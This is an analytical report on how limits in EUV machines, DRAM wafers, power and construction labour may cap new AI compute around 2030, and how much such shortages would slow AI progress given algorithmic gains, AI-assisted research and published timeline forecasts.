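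Enough memory for 200 gigawatts would take 34 million DRAM wafers a year. The industry makes very roughly 2 million a month, or 24 million a year, for all devices. Even 100 gigawatts would take 17 million, about 70% of current output. By this measure, memory could limit AI compute before EUV machines do, unless memory makers add a lot of factory capacity or get many more bits from each wafer.

Falling phone and PC sales can free some memory wafers for AI. Patel's firm expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to perhaps 800 million in 2026, while Chiam and colleagues' main forecast was a milder drop of 10 to 15% in consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. But HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 20 to 27% of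 that demand.

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new factories for several years. Patel does not expect meaningful new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. To speed this up, some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines, according to Epoch AI. ASML expects its memory-related system sales to grow by about 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic. By 2030 memory makers should have the buildings they lack now, and they will then compete with TSMC for the same EUV machines.

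3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically in a single chip, could reduce that competition by producing many more bits per EUV pass. Memory makers plan to introduce it around the end of the decade or early in the next one. But factories would need extensive refitting, so it will probably come too late to change the total for 2030.

Accelerator bandwidth has also grown far faster than memory makers' wafer output. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while the HBM market only about doubled in value between 2024 and 2025. A gigawatt of AI compute built in 2030 should therefore have much faster memory than one built in 2026, even with the same number of DRAM wafers.

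### Power at 100 and 200 gigawatts

Patel thinks that electricity will not be the main limit, because there are many ways to generate it. Three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines, with a combined output of about 60 gigawatts a year, but his firm tracks 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines. Expensive power matters little to buyers of accelerators, because doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50.

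His largest source is spare capacity. The American grid, at roughly 1,000 gigawatts, is sized for a few very hot days a year. If batteries and small backup plants covered those peaks, he says, data centres could use about 20% of the grid, or 200 gigawatts, that normally stands idle. He admits the regulation would be difficult.

That reserve can be used only once, however, while chip factories would deliver new accelerators every year. By Patel's count, more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States. If that share holds, adding 200 gigawatts of servers a year would require 170 to 180 gigawatts of new American power supply a year and use up the reserve in little more than a year. Adding 100 gigawatts of servers a year would require 85 to 90 gigawatts, and the reserve could cover a little over two years' growth while companies build new power plants.

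Construction workers may be harder to find than turbines. The host said that about 5,000 people worked at the peak on a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people. He put the number of electricians in the United States at about 800,000. Patel called labour a "humongous constraint". He expects builders to ease this constraint by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with their cooling and power equipment, and ship them ready to connect.

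## How much does limited chip supply slow AI progress?

Chip factories could plausibly support 80 to 150 gigawatts of new AI compute in 2030, less than AI companies want. How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from more chips rather than from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

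effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of algorithms

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Effective compute also accounts for more efficient algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations. A lab that learns to train an equally good model with a third of the operations triples its effective compute without more chips.

Suppose physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If a shortage cuts the growth of physical compute to twofold, effective compute grows sixfold a year. In logarithmic terms, that is about 18% slower, because ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82.

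Comparing 6 with 9 directly gives a loss of a third after one year, but after four years the totals would be 1,296 and 6,561, a loss of 80%. The logarithmic figure is 18% however long the slowdown lasts. It also fits the way models improve, since each tenfold increase in effective compute has tended to bring a roughly similar gain in ability.

The table keeps algorithms improving 3 times a year and changes only the growth of physical compute.

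| Physical compute, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Pace in logarithmic terms | Years to reach 1,000 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 100% | 3.1 |
| 2 times | 6 times | 82% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 68% | 4.6 |
| None | 3 times | 50% | 6.3 |

Even with no growth in chips, AI progress would continue at half the pace. This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress would not slow, which is its weak point because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

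### How fast are compute and algorithms growing?

The growth rates that forecasters use most come from Epoch AI's work in 2024. It estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Both estimates predate the shift to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and estimated somewhat faster algorithmic progress than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it.

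Chip supply probably can't sustain fourfold yearly growth in computing power. The range of 80 to 150 gigawatts for 2030 assumes that yearly additions grow 30 to 60% a year after 2027. Assuming each new gigawatt also does 40% more computing than one from the year before, the computing power added each year would grow 1.8 to 2.2 times. The case with twofold growth is therefore close to what the factories seem able to deliver. A single training run can grow faster for a while if a lab gives it a larger share of its chips, but going from 5% to 20% uses up most of that room.

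AI capability has grown faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

The newest estimate comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks in 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

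That finding weakens the case that limited chip supply greatly slows AI progress. If effective compute grew 9 times a year at the old pace, a pace 1.9 times as fast would require growth of 9^1.9, or about 65 times a year. If physical compute still grew 3 times a year, everything else would have to contribute a factor of about 22. Cutting physical compute growth from 3 times to 2 times a year would then slow progress by only about 10%.

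The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Pretraining improved fastest in a year of shortage

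In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct measure of how its base models (models after pretraining but before reinforcement learning) had improved. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

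In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate loss to compute, would instead suggest a slowdown, because each further multiplication of compute normally brings a smaller fall.

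Steady hardware growth can't explain such a bend. If effective pretraining compute had been growing by a factor of 9 a year before the break, and each doubling kept lowering loss by the same amount, the new pace would require growth by a factor of 9^7.1, or about 6 million, a year. It is more plausible that OpenAI's effective pretraining compute hardly grew before 2026. If it had been growing by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the new pace would require a factor of about 18, which a company could manage for a year by combining spare chips with stored-up research.

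A forum commenter, gw (2026), had made the same argument from public information in *gw's Shortform*. gw wrote that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and drew on unused computing capacity. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part of it to automation.

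The measurement has problems too. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the researcher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledged using little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score by itself.

Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Progress that is seven times faster on this measure is therefore far from seven times faster overall.

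Even so, the result weakens arguments that infer slow AI progress directly from slow chip growth. N3 wafers, memory and server CPUs were all scarce in 2026, yet OpenAI's base models improved faster than in any of the previous three years. A company can progress rapidly during a shortage if it has unused ideas and is using its chips badly. But if the commenter is right, the jump also depended on a reserve of compute that the company can use only once.

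### What AI companies do when chips run short

AI companies divide their chips between customers, experiments and large training runs. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, split evenly between customers and research, and customer demand triples in a year. If the lab's total compute also triples, so does its research compute. If the total only doubles and the lab serves every customer, customers take 150 of the 200 units and research stays at 50. A lab that puts revenue first therefore takes the whole shortfall out of research.

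To avoid this, a lab can raise prices, ration use, or improve the software that runs its models so that each chip serves more customers. Anthropic rationed use in August 2025, when it added weekly limits to its subscriptions.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier and its spending on computing was 382% higher, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Revenue per dollar spent on computing therefore rose from about $0.67 to about $1.71. More efficient models, better prices, a larger share of chips for customers, or some combination of these could explain the rise.

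In the same securities filing, which it amended in November ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic states that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that this has consistently been so. This is good evidence that the company is short of chips, because false statements in such a filing carry legal liability and the spending supports the claim. Still, a company selling shares has an incentive to report more demand than it can meet.

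Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). It would have ordered most of its third-quarter 2026 capacity between January and September 2025, when its revenue was at most about a twelfth as large. To cover the shortfall, it bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on these purchases. If the short-term price was only 13% higher than the long-term price, the difference would account for the entire loss ($4.43 billion × 1.13 ≈ $5 billion). Anthropic expects to use even more short-term computing in the near term.

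The money secures chips for Anthropic but adds few to the world's supply in the short run. Some of it pays for capacity that others would have used, and some keeps older accelerators in use at rents that have risen with the shortage. Anthropic's long-term commitments, which add up to about $895 billion, may do more to expand supply because they give chip designers and foundries a reason to build. About half of the total is due before December 2030.

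AI companies' own staff have become large users of the scarce chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay, which was 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Because chips are scarce, agents that help with research take compute from the experiments they are supposed to speed up.

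### Why a CPU shortage acts differently

A CPU shortage slows reinforcement learning and agent products first and barely affects pretraining or plain chat, whereas an accelerator shortage slows everything an AI company does.

Suppose 40% of a lab's accelerators do reinforcement learning, and a shortage of sandboxes makes each training step take 25% longer. The lab completes 20% fewer steps, so it loses 8% of its total accelerator work. Losing 20% of its accelerators would reduce that work by 20%. The lab can reduce the 8% loss by using idle accelerators to serve customers or pretrain models.

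An AI lab also has more ways to replace missing CPUs than missing accelerators. It can share cores between sandboxes, move environments to Arm chips or rent ordinary cloud servers that would otherwise host websites. Because sandboxes cost little compared with GPUs, it can outbid most other users of those servers. Nobody outside the AI industry has a comparable stock of accelerators to rent out.

The damage could still exceed the 8% if reinforcement learning produces a large share of new capability, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A long CPU shortage would therefore slow the kind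 of training behind some of the fastest recent gains. It would also slow AI companies' internal research agents, which need their own sandboxes.

### Does compute or research limit progress?

Researchers who find better algorithms use two inputs: the work of thinking up and coding ideas, and the compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

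pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by AI. Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it.

The formula accounts for the effect of a chip shortage on algorithmic progress, which the worked case left out. If physical compute doubles in a year instead of tripling, research compute ends the year a third lower than it would have been, and software progress is 17% slower. Algorithms then improve about 2.5 times a year instead of 3, so effective compute grows 5 times instead of 6. On a logarithmic scale, that is 27% slower than the original growth of 9 times, compared with 18% in the worked case. The gap widens every year that the shortage lasts, because research compute falls further behind.

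Closing the gap in this case would take 39% more research labour, and Anthropic staff report much larger productivity gains than that from AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's finding that users of the company's best internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive on average. These figures come from informal polls, and people judge their own productivity poorly. Time saved on writing code also doesn't shorten a training run.

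METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more research compute, so the extra chips account for some of the acceleration. By this accounting, AI's share falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but faster growth in the compute used for experiments could still be one. Human labour grew too, as Anthropic had about 170% more employees than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

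Another explanation for the acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, rather than AI researchers or extra experiments. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and in Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for the first speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. The second may have come from Anthropic making the same change to its training a year later. If so, the acceleration could continue only as long as Anthropic could add more compute to that training.

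OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In Greenblatt's formula, those two losses are equal only if the exponent on compute is about 0.59, rather than 0.45. Taken literally, the answers also imply that agents speed up research by about 23%, far less than METR's estimate for Anthropic. Survey answers are weak evidence, but these come from people who work with both inputs every day, and they suggest that compute is at least as scarce as labour.

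The argument for ideas as the main limit is that researchers have often overlooked simple ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post on perplexity, expects that AI could find many of them and bring a burst of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as early as 2027. But a proof can be tested without a training run, and Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments. METR saw no significant limit from training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this result, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in.

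Computing power and research labour both clearly matter, but their relative importance probably depends on how much AI labour is available. When a company can run thousands of competent research agents, ideas and code become plentiful and more experiments have to wait for chips. A chip shortage would therefore slow mostly automated AI research more than the 2023 shortage slowed research at the time, unless the agents become much better at choosing which experiments to run.

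### How AI forecasts treat chip limits

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

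Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's report, from which they infer that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. That is consistent with counting 80% of the 0.9 by which METR's estimate exceeds 1. With Tadepalli's share of less than half, the figure would be below 1.45, and the forecast would presumably move later.

Chip supply has little direct influence on most of the group's methods. Several of them extend recent trends linearly or exponentially, which gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A shortage affects these forecasts only if it has already changed the trend. For another method, a simple model, the researcher Tom Davidson assumes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. He therefore assumes an answer to the dispute over whether progress needs more compute.

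The group's main model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), does account for hardware. It estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. Slower growth in physical compute delays the date when a lab reaches that level. If the target were 100 times today's effective compute, sixfold annual growth instead of ninefold would delay reaching it by about six months. For a target 10,000 times today's level, the delay would be about 11 months.

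*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and human labour to reduce the pace further, before counting any help from AI. Nine months later, they thought that help was arriving faster than their model had predicted. Their forecasts therefore include a hardware slowdown, but they expect automation to outweigh it.

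Others put less weight on the recent jump. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the leap to Anthropic's Mythos model might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation for the year as a whole. In February, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simpler version of the AI Futures model (listed among METR's *Notes*), which put 99% automation of AI research at about 2032.

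How much chip supply matters depends heavily on which of these dates is right. If the date is around 2027, most of the chips are already in use, in production or on order, so limits on EUV machines and memory factories would come too late to change it much. If it is around 2032, those limits would have several years to slow both the largest training runs and the experiments behind better algorithms.
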